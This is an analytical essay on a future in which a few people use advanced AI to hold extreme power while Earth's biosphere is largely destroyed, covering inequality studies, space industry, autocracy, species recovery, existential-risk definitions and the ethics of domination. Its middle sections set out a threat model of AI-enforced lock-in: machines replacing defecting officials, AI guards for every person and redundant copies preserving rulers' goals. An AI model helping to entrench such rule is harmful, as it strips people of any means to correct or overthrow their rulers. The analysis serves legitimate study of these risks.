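*Economic Inequality Predicts Biodiversity Loss* (Mikkelson, Gonzalez and Peterson, 2007) compared income inequality in 45 countries in 1989 with the number of threatened plant and vertebrate species in 2004, after allowing for population, income per head and the total number of species. A country whose Gini coefficient was 10% higher had about 18% more threatened species. Among 45 US states, those with more unequal incomes in 1969 had more resident bird species in decline between 1966 and 2005.

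These striking results might not reflect an effect of inequality. Mikkelson and colleagues also checked whether countries or states that had become more unequal had more threatened or declining species, and found no significant link. They didn't control for democracy and say that future studies should.

Holland, Peterson and Gonzalez (2009), in *A cross-national analysis of how economic inequality predicts biodiversity loss*, compared 50 countries and concluded that inequality helps to predict the share of species under threat. Holland's master's thesis on the same question, *Economic Inequality and Biodiversity Loss* (2007), suggests that the link is fragile. Across 64 countries, adding inequality data from the late 1980s to a model with population density, income and the share of species found nowhere else raised the variation explained from 40% to 45%. With data from the 1990s the link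 disappeared, possibly because inequality had just risen sharply in many European countries as the Soviet Union broke up. In a finer-grained study of American birds, inequality didn't significantly improve the predictions.

Holland also found that communist countries tended to have a smaller share of threatened species than otherwise similar countries, although the difference wasn't significant in the model that included every variable. This is awkward for Boyce, who cites the Soviet Union as a place where incomes were fairly equal, power was very unequal, and the environment suffered badly. If unequal power were the real cause, communist countries should have done worse. Both claims could still be true, since a country can poison its rivers without threatening many species.

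Scruggs ran two cross-national tests and found that inequality didn't systematically explain differences in environmental quality. Together, the studies give moderate support to the claim that political rights reduce local pollution, and weaker support to the claim that unequal incomes endanger species. They provide very little evidence about the outcome discussed here, because the rulers of every country they covered needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers, and the highest national Gini coefficient that Mikkelson and colleagues mention is 0.68.

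### Damage shared among rivals

Boyce's formula describes a society that makes one decision. If several powerful owners make separate decisions, the number of owners also matters. Suppose each new unit of industry earns its builder 3 and does the owners 10 in total damage, split equally among them.

| Number of owners | Builder's share of the damage | Builder's gain or loss | Does each owner build? |
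|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −7 | No |
| 2 | 5 | −2 | No |
| 3 | 3.3 | −0.3 | No |
| 4 | 2.5 | +0.5 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | +1 | Yes |
| 10 | 1 | +2 | Yes |

A single ruler doesn't build because the ruler would suffer all of the damage, but five owners each build because they suffer only a fifth of the damage from their own industry. If each builds one unit, each earns 3 and suffers 10 from all five units, so they all end up worse off than if none had built. A few rivals might therefore do more harm to the planet than one dictator would.

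Economists have argued for decades about how inequality affects conservation. As Holland explains, Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that when a small group controls a resource, its members have a strong reason to conserve it, while Elinor Ostrom thought that inequality makes it harder for people to cooperate. Jean-Marie Baland and Jean-Philippe Platteau combined these ideas in 1999, suggesting that conservation works worst at middling levels of inequality. Holland looked for this pattern in data on threatened species and found no significant sign of it, but countries today cover only part of the possible range of inequality, and none is close to having a single owner.

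In the example, neither the dictator nor the five owners consider damage to other people, so every decision in the table would be the same even if each unit also did 1,000 worth of damage to the rest of humanity. The dictator's restraint also depends on being unable to avoid the damage. With machine-made food, filtered air and a cooled palace, a ruler might suffer only 2 instead of 10, and would then build as readily as anyone else. Any remaining restraint would have to come from liking the living world or fearing that the machines might fail.

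The world's nearly 200 governments already have the same problem as the five owners. Cutting the number of decision-makers to five doesn't change the incentives much, and it makes agreement easier. The owners get 0 each if they all hold back and −7 each if they all build, so they would all gain from a deal. An owner who cheated would gain 1, then lose 7 in every later round if the others responded by building too. The deal is hard to keep mainly if industry brings power as well as income, because the cheat might become strong enough to ignore the others.

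### The price of sparing Earth

Owners with industry in space could spare Earth and give up almost nothing. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Shulman says that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth does. Computer chips could run in orbit and send back useful results, such as drug designs. Someone who could use the whole solar system but left Earth alone would give up about one part in two billion of these resources, so even a very slight fondness for forests would be reason enough to do it.

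*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, an online essay, quotes and criticises the land plan in AI 2040, a scenario about the future of AI. In the plan, by 2036 industry is in special economic zones, where a gigantic strip mine might lie next to a city-sized factory full of robots. There are also "arcologies", tall complexes of homes and shops surrounded by nature. The other 99% of the world consists of historic and nature preserves that look much as they did in 2025, and most of the robot economy's activity is shifting to space.

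The 99% includes Paris and New York as well as Yosemite, and presumably a great deal of farmland, so the figure overstates the benefit to wildlife. Nature preserves now cover about 18%, according to the essay. The essay also objects that the scenario doesn't explain why anyone would set this land aside, who would choose the sites for factories, or what would happen to people who refused to move. If the market decided, the richest communities would probably protect their own surroundings first. If people gradually moved to the arcologies, buildings would collapse and nobody would manage the parks.

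Abandonment would harm historic towns, but many wild species would benefit. Large mammals are abundant in the evacuated zone around Chernobyl despite the radiation. Commenters on the essay add that farming takes up most of the land people use, and that it could move indoors if electricity and labour were cheap enough.

One of the commenters thinks that early superintelligent AI would need at most 1% of the planet's surface, and probably 10 to 10,000 times less. This is plausible only for a fairly small economy, or for one powered by something other than solar panels on the ground. With the panels described earlier, 0.1% of Earth's surface would supply about 28 TW, somewhat more than the world's current total energy use. At the bottom of the range, the panels would supply only half of what data centres used in 2025. AI 2040's plan is workable if most industry moves to space, but it doesn't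 describe what would happen if an industrial explosion stayed on the ground.

Moving to space could also harm Earth if the owners were careless. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how a civilisation could take Mercury apart and use the material to surround the sun with solar collectors near Mercury's orbit. Each round of mining and building would take five years, and the collectors from one round would power the next. Mercury would be gone in 31 years. If the collectors covered every direction, Earth would get almost no sunlight. Plants would stop growing, and the surface would freeze within months, although the oceans would take centuries to freeze. There would be little warning, because the collectors would hardly dim the sun for the first 27 years or so, and most of the dimming would come in the last two or three.

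Letting all of Earth's sunlight through would mean leaving empty only about 1 part in 135 of the area that the collectors cover. The simplest estimate is lower, about 1 part in 25,000, because it treats the sun as a point and leaves empty only the narrow band of sky that Earth moves along in a year, as seen from the sun. But the sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, so a gap that narrow would let through less than 1% of the sunlight that Earth now receives.

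Ordinary orbits can't avoid the band anyway, because every orbit around the sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit. It would be better for each collector to turn edge-on when it passed between Earth and the sun. Only about one collector in 73,000 would be in the way at any moment, so the owners would lose almost nothing.

They would also have to aim the collectors' waste heat away from Earth. Nearly all the energy that a complete set of collectors absorbed would eventually leave as heat, and if that heat spread evenly in every direction, Earth would receive about twice as much energy as it does now. None of this looks difficult for people who can dismantle a planet, but someone has to care enough to include it in the design and to keep replacing collectors that fail and drift into Earth's sunlight.

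### Racing before space is ready

Only people who can already expand beyond Earth give up little by sparing it. Before such expansion is possible, Earth has almost all the resources people can use, and an owner who leaves land alone may fall behind rivals who don't.

Suppose two rivals have equal economies that double every year. One keeps its industry on 1% of its land, and the other uses all of it. While 1% is enough, the restraint doesn't slow the first rival's growth. Once that land is full, the first rival stops growing until it can expand in space. After one year it is half the size of the other, and after five years a thirty-second. A rival with 32 times as much industry could probably take the remaining 99% by force, so the first rival might lose everything by sparing nature. Shulman likewise expects that countries that hold back could lose their power to rivals whose economies had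 grown many times larger.

The length of this gap therefore matters more than the eventual cost of sparing Earth. Solar panels on 1% of the world's land would supply about 80 TW, four times today's total energy use. An economy that doubled every year would outgrow this supply two years after it reached today's size. Nuclear reactors need much less land and could allow about three more doublings before waste heat warmed the planet by more than a degree. So most of the land might be spared if self-copying industry in space arrived within about five years of the economy reaching today's size.

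Energy needs probably wouldn't delay moving industry into space. If it takes a billion joules to put a kilogram into orbit, including making the fuel, a twentieth of the world's present energy use could launch about 30 million tonnes a year. The harder part is building factories that can mine, smelt and replicate away from Earth, which nobody has done. Armstrong and Sandberg's five-year rounds are also much slower than the yearly doublings that people forecast for automated industry on Earth. If industry on Earth doubled every year, factories and panels could cover the continents long before the collectors at Mercury captured much energy. But machines good enough to double in a year on Earth might also work faster in space, and nobody has much evidence about either speed.

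Rivals could agree to keep industry off most of the land until then. Satellites can easily spot a new strip mine or a thousand square kilometres of panels, so cheating would be much harder to hide than it is with most weapons. But the other rivals would have to enforce the agreement quickly. If they took three years to prove a violation and decide how to respond, the cheat could be eight times as large as each of them by then.

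A race also affects who ends up in charge. The winner is likely to be an owner who built as fast as possible rather than one who sacrificed growth to save a rainforest. The winner might still value rainforests and, with no rivals left, could stop building on Earth and move industry into space without hurry, but many species might already be extinct.

Extreme inequality of power doesn't imply that most of the biosphere will be destroyed. A single secure ruler with access to space could save nearly all of it while giving up very little, so even a mild preference for saving it would be reason enough. The danger is much greater with several rivals who don't trust each other and can't yet expand beyond Earth. If we knew only that a few people had taken control of the world, we should expect more ecological damage than if power had stayed widely shared, but mainly because of what those people probably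 did to take control.

Extreme inequality of power and the destruction of most of the biosphere are also likely to occur together because the same machines make both possible, which has little to do with how rulers behave. A world with one of these problems probably has the technology for the other.

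## Whether the outcome could be reversed

Transformative AI might make extreme inequality of power harder to reverse than the destruction of the biosphere. This would be a change from the past, since people have overthrown many dictators but have not yet restored a wild population of an extinct species. After past mass extinctions, however, life has recovered its variety within roughly ten million years, and a regime enforced by machines could in principle last longer than that.

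### How autocracies have ended

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, studied 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group the leaders come from, so Iran's monarchy and the clerical state that replaced it in 1979 count as two regimes. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes in these autocracies led to democracy. The regime fell in only about 45% of leadership changes, and more than half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy. They also found preliminary evidence that democracy is less likely to follow a dictator with wide personal discretion, which the rulers in this outcome would have.

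Democracy could become likely over many changes of ruler even if each change is unlikely to lead to it. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will. If AI cut the chance to 2%, ten changes would give only an 18% chance. AI might also make changes of ruler much rarer.

The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders removed 205 of them in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Replacing officers and officials with machines would therefore block the most common way such leaders were removed.

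| What has ended autocracies | How AI could prevent it | How it might still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders turn on the ruler | Machines replace the people who could defect | The ruler still needs engineers, suppliers or partners |
| The people revolt | Machines watch everyone and never hesitate to fire | Rebels get capable AI of their own |
| The ruler dies | Medicine prevents ageing, or an AI system carries on the ruler's policies | An accident or a murder brings in a successor with other ideas |
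| A foreign power intervenes | The regime already dominates the world | A rival keeps up |
| The economy fails | Robot soldiers need power and parts but no wages | A shared fault stops the machines |

It isn't clear how much the death of rulers has mattered. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power before they grow old, but when one of the few who die in office is replaced, the regime may survive and change its policies. Mao's party still rules China, but it abandoned his economic policies within a few years of his death.

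In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines that Stalin could copy his mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Such a regime might last indefinitely if no outsider interfered. But each copy would want its own comfort and safety, so the copies could come into conflict and would have good reason to distrust one another. An AI system with no wishes of its own would be a safer choice for a dictator.

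MacAskill also thinks people in such a dictatorship would probably support it, because the regime could design new people, digital or biological, to approve of it. The regime would then have no need to spy on them. But it couldn't design the people who were already alive when it took over, so a revolt would be most likely in its first decades.

Removing the ruler wouldn't necessarily spread power. If a coup killed a dictator who commanded a robot army, the plotters would inherit the army and would depend on the public no more than the dictator did. To spread power, people would also have to take the robots apart or put them under shared control.

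### Could a regime last for millions of years?

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed argument that lock-in is possible. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. With AGI, they argue, people could build an institution that pursued almost any goals they chose for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. They say much less about whether anybody would. Their argument has three premises:

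1. An institution can preserve its goals without losing any detail.
2. AI systems can keep interpreting and enforcing those goals.
3. Nothing outside the institution can destroy it.

Written constitutions don't preserve goals well, because judges have to guess what the drafters would have thought about problems they didn't foresee. An institution with AGI could store a mind that understood the founders' wishes and consult it when such problems arose. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

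Computers can also guard against damage to a stored mind by keeping several copies. If each of $n$ copies has a chance $p$ of becoming damaged in a given year, the chance that most of them are damaged in the same year is

$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Suppose $p$ is 1%, and machines compare the copies every year and repair any that differ from the majority. With three copies, a majority would be damaged in the same year about once every 3,400 years. With nine, this would happen about once every 80 million years. The formula assumes that copies fail independently, which is reasonable when chips wear out but not when a war or a design flaw affects all of them.

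Enforcement requires AI that reliably does what its designers intend, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime would face an easier version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and the regime could ban competing systems, so it could use very slow and expensive checks. To keep the AI's goals from changing as it learned, the regime could restart an original copy for each hard decision. Several copies could receive the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions, and copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more.

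The premise about outside threats applies to an institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically. It could keep everything it needed in many places, so a local disaster wouldn't destroy it. Global natural disasters are rare. Ord puts the existential risk from all of them at about 1 in 10,000 a century, and at that rate a civilisation would last a million years on average before such a catastrophe. Machines running on nuclear power could also survive an asteroid winter that killed every crop.

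The institution could also assign an AI guard to every person. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, so guarding eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or about seven times world output. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and an automated economy would be far richer.

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and outside threats solid, and their argument about enforcement somewhat less certain. They are most confident that a regime could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by preventing all change. To last billions of years, a regime would have to leave Earth before the sun made the planet uninhabitable, and it might meet aliens.

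A regime wouldn't need to be this stable when it took power. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi, describes a dictator who can at first hold power for only ten years, uses them to secure another twenty, and gets AGI during that time. If a regime has a 20% chance of falling each century, it has only about a 1% chance of lasting 2,000 years. But if its rulers halve the risk each century, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, it has about a 65% chance of never falling. Resistance is therefore worth far more early on, when the regime is more likely to fall.

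### What could still loosen its hold

An AI system that keeps learning might come to understand its goals differently. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, points out that new evidence can change what a concept means. Machines ordered to protect "the nation" forever would need to decide whether the nation included digital copies of its citizens, and each such decision would affect the next.

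A regime could avoid such questions by banning philosophy, or even all technological progress. This might keep its goals stable, but it would be unable to invent solutions to unexpected problems, and a planet with a ruined biosphere might have many. Drift is therefore a more serious problem for rulers who want their civilisation to keep developing than for rulers who would accept stagnation.

Several rulers would first have to agree on what to lock in. Today, treaties between hostile powers are fragile because either side can break them later. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the parties could design AI systems to carry out the compromise and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. An agreement enforced this way could settle disputes that might otherwise have broken up an oligarchy. Ordinary people would have the best chance of exploiting a quarrel among the rulers before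 they signed such an agreement.

Rulers might also change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would want to create an institution that even they could never change. Someone who lived for 10,000 years would have time to tire of cruelty or to regret the loss of forests. But MacAskill warns that people may learn to edit their own beliefs and desires, and that a zealot might choose to become incapable of doubt. A less extreme ruler could avoid anyone with a good argument. A change of heart may be the main hope if one person's hold on power is completely secure, but nobody else could rely on it.

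Lock-in is hard to define when rulers could change society but never will. Ord defines it as people finding key features of a civilisation "almost impossible to change". MacAskill objects that this leaves out such rulers. He prefers Finnveden and colleagues' definition, under which lock-in happens when an event greatly narrows the range of likely long-run outcomes. Whether rulers can't change society or won't hardly matters to people outside the ruling group, since they can't change anything in either case.

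Surviving rivals would undermine the argument more directly, because it assumes that one institution dominates. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries could defeat it. Even peaceful rivals can weaken a regime. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. In space, however, rivalry might make the outcome more permanent. MacAskill and Assadi think a group that held a star system could probably defend it against a much stronger attacker because of the distances between systems. Whoever claimed a system first might then keep it indefinitely.

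Lock-in remains a speculative idea. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) identified it as one of the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century and called his earlier treatment "pretty hand-wavy". *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, criticises MacAskill's 2022 book for treating technology as the cause of lock-in while neglecting the institutions that keep a society diverse. This is a fair criticism of predictions that lock-in will happen, but a weaker reply to Finnveden and colleagues, who claim only that it could. Those institutions also could not constrain a regime that had already abolished them.

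MacAskill and Assadi think some kind of lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction, though they base this on judgement rather than calculation. Lock-in could also preserve something good, such as basic rights. The argument shows that permanent rule by a few people is possible if they control the world, can make AI obey them, and want to rule forever. No regime has yet met either of the first two conditions.

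### How long living things take to recover

After a mass extinction, life needs millions of years to regain its variety. In 2000, James Kirchner and Anne Weil reported that new groups of marine animals tended to appear fastest about ten million years after extinctions peaked. Complex ecosystems took eight or nine million years to return after the Permian-Triassic extinction, according to a 2012 review by Zhong-Qiang Chen and Michael Benton. Matt Davis and colleagues calculated in 2018 that evolution would need three to five million years just to make up for the mammal losses they expected over the next 50 years, even if extinctions then fell back to their natural rate.

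Ecosystems recover much faster if their species survive somewhere nearby. Lourens Poorter and colleagues (2021) studied tropical forests that had grown back on abandoned farmland and pasture, and estimated how long each feature took to reach 90% of its value in old forest.

| What recovers | Time |
|---|---|
| Soil | Less than 10 years |
| How the plants function | Less than 25 years |
| Forest structure and number of tree species | 25 to 60 years |
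| Total plant matter and the original mix of species | More than 120 years |
| Variety of species after a mass extinction | Several million years |
| A particular species, once nobody has living cells or a record of it | Never |

The first four rows describe land that still had soil and usually had old forest close enough for birds and bats to carry seeds from it. A continent covered by solar panels and strip mines for a century would have little of either. A centimetre of topsoil typically takes centuries to form naturally.

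Stored seeds could speed up the return of plants. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island, holds more than 1.3 million samples, mostly of crops. When the war in Syria cut scientists off from an important collection near Aleppo, they withdrew duplicates from the vault in 2015, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later sent fresh seeds back. The Millennium Seed Bank in England stores seeds of wild plants, but from only around 40,000 species, roughly a tenth of known plant species. Many trees, including oaks, have seeds that die when dried, so ordinary freezers can't preserve them.

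Animals are harder to bring back. In 2020, scientists cloned a black-footed ferret from cells frozen in 1988, and domestic ferrets supplied the egg and the womb. If every related species had died out, replacing these would have required technology that doesn't exist. Starting from only a stored genome would be harder still, because someone would first have to build a working cell around it.

Some animals also need knowledge that isn't in their genes. Brett Jesmer and colleagues found in 2018 that bighorn sheep moved to unfamiliar land mostly stopped migrating, and the herds took decades to learn new routes. Animals bred from frozen cells would have no elders to learn from. Keepers or robots might teach them something useful, but nobody could check whether their ancestors knew the same things.

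Advanced AI could probably solve many of the technical problems, but it couldn't recover information that no longer existed anywhere. Biologists have named about two million species, and there may be several million more. If most habitats disappeared before anyone had sampled them, the unnamed species would be lost permanently, along with whatever people might have learned from them. An owner who planned to build over a continent could therefore preserve a great deal by first using machines to collect cells and seeds from every species they could find. This would cost almost nothing compared with the construction.

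### Who would restore it

Restoration would need land as well as living material. On the earlier estimates, food, water and cooling for eight billion people would take just under 6 TW. Solar panels could supply that from about 110,000 square kilometres, less than 0.1% of Earth's land. A society that mainly wanted to keep people comfortable could return almost all other land to nature, though it would have to give up most of its industry or move it to space.

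As long as a few people held power, they would decide whether to restore the biosphere. A ruler who wanted forests back could order their restoration without giving anyone else a vote, so the ecological damage might be partly reversed while the political damage remained. Rulers who feared each other would be less likely to make room for forests by dismantling their factories before their rivals did.

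Even if people regained power, they might not choose to restore the biosphere. In 1995 the biologist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks of its youth as normal, and so failed to notice the long decline. Similarly, if nobody alive had seen a forest, voters might think that a park with 20 kinds of tree was enough.

A long delay would also destroy the stored seeds and cells needed for restoration. Even frozen seeds eventually die, so somebody has to grow fresh ones, and frozen cells must be kept reliably cold. The permafrost around the Svalbard seed vault is a backup if the cooling fails, but it would thaw on a much hotter planet. Most collections might still be usable if the regime fell after 50 years, but very little would be left after 5,000 years unless its machines had maintained the collections throughout.

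### The argument that it is not existential

People who rank the outcome below existential catastrophe usually rely on something like this argument:

1. Humans survive.
2. Enough knowledge survives to run an advanced civilisation.
3. The resources beyond Earth remain available.
4. Later people can still change who holds power and what they do with it.
5. So humanity keeps most of its long-term potential, and the outcome is not an existential catastrophe.

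*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes similar conditions for a catastrophe to remain non-existential, but also allows for a collapse from which people can rebuild, even if what they rebuild doesn't resemble today's institutions.

Humans survive this outcome by definition, but they would have less protection against later extinction. Their survival would also matter more with most of the biosphere destroyed. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably develop a technological civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth has left. This would be much less likely if most mammals had died out too.

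Knowledge would probably survive, since machines could store many copies of every library. But most people might lose access to it, or the skill to use it, if the machines' owners kept advanced AI to themselves. This would matter a great deal if the owners and their machines suddenly disappeared. As long as the machines kept running, civilisation as a whole would still have the knowledge.

The premise about resources is physically true, since turning Earth into an industrial site doesn't affect the other planets or distant stars. But humanity benefits from these resources only if somebody uses them well. If the same few people claimed every star system permanently, only they could use the resources. Whether the resources count as part of humanity's potential therefore depends on whether control can change, or on what the rulers want.

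So the argument depends mainly on institutions being able to change. If machines permanently enforced the wishes of a few people who wanted monuments to themselves across the galaxy and kept everyone else poor and afraid, the result would be an unrecoverable dystopia in Ord's sense, and therefore an existential catastrophe. This would be true even if humanity survived with its knowledge intact and abundant resources. Restoring every forest on Earth wouldn't change that classification, but a realistic chance of overthrowing the rulers would.

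The outcome could still be non-existential under a permanent regime if its rulers had good enough aims, but that would mean relying on the character of people who had taken over the world. Anyone who calls the outcome non-existential is therefore predicting either that the regime will fall or that its rulers will turn out to be decent. History supports the first prediction quite well when a regime depends on people, but gives little support for it when a regime does not.

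### Does the line mislead?

MacAskill and Assadi think that drawing a sharp line around existential catastrophes leads people to neglect other permanent losses. Their target is a rule that Bostrom called Maxipok: to do the most good, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Let $P$ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ the expected value of the future if people avoid it, counting a catastrophe as worth zero. The benefit of an action $x$, compared with a baseline $b$ of doing nothing useful, is

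$$(P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b)$$

The first term is the benefit from making catastrophe less likely, which is the only benefit Maxipok covers. The second is the benefit from improving the futures in which no catastrophe happens.

In one example, terrorists with biological weapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would eliminate the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and make the future 5% worse. If the future is otherwise worth 100, the government adds 1 by preventing extinction and subtracts 5 by making life worse, yet it is still the right choice under Maxipok.

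The same reasoning applies to permanent rule by a few people. If it reduced the value of humanity's future by 30%, it would not be an existential catastrophe under either of Greaves's thresholds, but preventing it would be worth as much as eliminating a 30% risk of extinction.

Maxipok would work well if nearly every future were either close to the best possible or close to worthless, since few futures would then fall in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it. The first is that any fairly good civilisation will eventually work out what is best and do it. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what was best and not care. The second is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. But suffering has no obvious limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously. The third is that the best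 use of resources may be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, so any future without it is nearly worthless by comparison. They are agnostic about this, but even if it is true, one group might use its share of space in the best way while others wasted theirs, and the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes.

Commenters on *Against Maxipok* defend a weaker form of the rule. One points out that Bostrom himself called it "at best" a rule of thumb, so a few counterexamples don't refute it. The same commenter suspects that most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. If so, most of these lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, and few would fall outside the rule. Another commenter argues that Maxipok is easier for countries to agree on. The US, China and Russia might all promise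 not to end the world, but they would struggle to agree on which values should shape it.

The reply about agreement is persuasive for diplomacy, but the guess about 10% is harder to assess. Rule by a few people seems a poor fit for that guess, because what they did with the future would depend so much on who they were. Some rulers might leave most people free and rich, some might keep them barely alive, and many would fall somewhere in between. MacAskill and Assadi also keep a threshold, and propose paying attention to any event that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Permanent rule by a few people would easily meet that threshold, whether or not it counted as existential.

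## How bad the outcome would be

Philosophers disagree about whether extreme inequality of power is bad in itself, and the disagreement is clearest when nobody seems to suffer from it. Suppose one woman owns every food factory, power station and robot on Earth. She gives everybody a large income, good doctors and complete freedom to speak, travel and worship. She has never cut anyone off and nobody expects her to, but she could do it to anyone at any time, and no court could stop her.

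### Living under a kind owner

On a welfare view, which judges a society only by how well people's lives go, very little is wrong with this outcome. Very unequal incomes do limited harm, because the same amount of extra money helps the poor more than the rich. Suppose each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, and automation makes the economy a hundred times larger. With equal shares, everyone would become a hundred times richer. If the owner takes 90% of all output, everyone else still becomes ten times richer. They get half the gain in well-being that equal shares would give them, because a tenfold rise contains half as many doublings as a hundredfold rise.

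The owner might change her mind, and that risk matters on the welfare view. If she had a 0.1% chance each year of cutting off any given person, about one person in 13 would lose everything during an 80-year life. But the complaint weakens as the risk falls, and it disappears for anyone who is sure she will stay kind.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's view implies that everyone but the owner is unfree. He argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that freedom is the absence of domination, and that one person dominates another if they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if they never do. A slave with a kind master may always do as they like, but only with his permission, so they have good reason to watch his moods and flatter him. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit suggests asking whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference, which people probably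 can't do with an owner whose goodwill they depend on for drinking water.

Elizabeth Anderson's account of equality leads to a similar verdict. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she argues that egalitarians should aim to end oppression so that people can live together as equals, and she criticises those who mainly want to compensate people for bad luck. She later distinguished hierarchies of command, esteem and standing. The owner commands everybody. The owner also has higher standing, because her interests always count and other people's count only if she wants them to. Her modesty might prevent a hierarchy of esteem, but the other two hierarchies would remain even if everyone's income doubled.

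A small change to the example shows how these views differ from the welfare view. Suppose the owner hands control of the food supply to a court that she can't dismiss, and everyone still receives exactly what they did before. Someone who already trusted her completely would gain no welfare. On Pettit's view, people gain a lot of freedom, because the owner can no longer starve anyone without persuading the court. On Anderson's view, people can now make claims instead of only asking for favours.

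In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales counts a group of humans using AI to seize power as one form of human disempowerment. Under the kind owner, people would lose power over what happens to them but gain much more power to do things, such as travel anywhere or recover from any illness. Whether they would lose or gain overall depends on how much each kind of power matters.

Matthew Kramer, a critic of Pettit, imagines a gentle giant who is strong enough to rule his neighbours but wants only to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the neighbours are free, because the giant is so unlikely to interfere with them. Another critic, Thomas Simpson, points out that in any society enough people could band together against someone if they chose to, so complete freedom from domination may be impossible. Both objections have force, but they make domination a matter of degree. The owner's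 domination would be far greater than the kind Simpson describes, because she could change her mind on her own, without millions of people having to agree on a victim.

The owner does seem to wrong people just by keeping such power when she could give it up, but this seems less bad than mass hunger. Many people would probably prefer a rich life under her rule to a short, poor one in a democracy, and they wouldn't obviously be making a mistake.

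### What wild nature is worth

The usual case for protecting nature is that it is useful to people. The Conversation's *Is an ethic of biodiversity enough?* objects that people might one day build artificial systems that do the work of ecosystems. The argument would then fail just when the owners of those systems had the least reason to leave anything alive. If the biosphere were destroyed, people would still lose the pleasure of wild places, whatever they might have learned from unstudied species, and a backup in case the artificial systems failed.

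*Thinking like a mountain*, a paper on healthcare ethics, draws a more cautious argument from the ecologist Aldo Leopold. Leopold thought that conquerors of nature act as if they know which parts of the living community are valuable and which are worthless, and always turn out not to know. This ignorance is a strong reason for restraint today. It would be a weaker reason for rulers whose AI systems understood ecosystems far better than any biologist does, though those rulers might also overrate their AI.

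Richard Routley (1973) wanted to show that nature has value apart from its value to people. In *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?*, he imagines the last man on Earth, who spends his remaining time destroying every living thing he can, painlessly if possible. He harms no other person, now or later. Most people still think he does something wrong, so they must believe that something besides human interests matters.

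A second version of Routley's example is closer to the outcome discussed here. In this version, the last people know they can't have children. They humanely kill every wild animal, farm all the arable land intensively and replace the forests with quarries and plantations, perhaps to keep themselves busy. Their conduct seems appalling, even though it breaks no rule that protects only human interests.

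Perhaps the last man seems wicked only because he is a vandal, and we would judge his character just as harshly if he smashed rocks. The last people example answers this objection only in part, because the people in it have such poor reasons for the destruction they cause. Rulers who cleared the same land to feed billions or cure diseases would look far less wicked. Routley's examples are good evidence that destroying wild nature is bad in itself, but they don't show how bad, because we would condemn someone for destroying almost anything of value for nothing.

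Ecocentrists, who hold that whole ecosystems matter for their own sake, give nature much more weight. Some think an ecosystem can matter more than the people or animals in it. *Greening the Universe* defends this view partly by arguing that life and evolution are extraordinary wherever they occur, which might lead an ecocentrist to spread life to other planets. But according to *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension* (Jebari and Sandberg, 2022), most ecocentrists want to protect existing ecosystems and don't accept that new ones elsewhere would make up for losing them. The philosopher Holmes Rolston thinks part of an ecosystem's value comes from its particular evolutionary history, and calls the destruction of a species "super killing".

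For anyone who shares Rolston's view, an owner couldn't make up for a ruined continent by building gardens in orbit. If, as Robert Elliot argues, an object's value depends partly on its origin, a forest that robots regrew from frozen seeds might look perfect and still be worth less than the one it replaced.

### Wild animals that suffer

Having fewer wild animals might also be good if most wild animals' lives aren't worth living. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng and the philosopher Oscar Horta have both taken this possibility seriously. Many species produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which starve, fall ill or get eaten within days. If a pair of frogs produces 2,000 offspring and the population stays level, two live to replace their parents and 1,998 die early, or 999 for each survivor. If each early death is bad for the frog that dies, each survivor's life has to be good enough to offset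 999 such deaths for the total to come out even.

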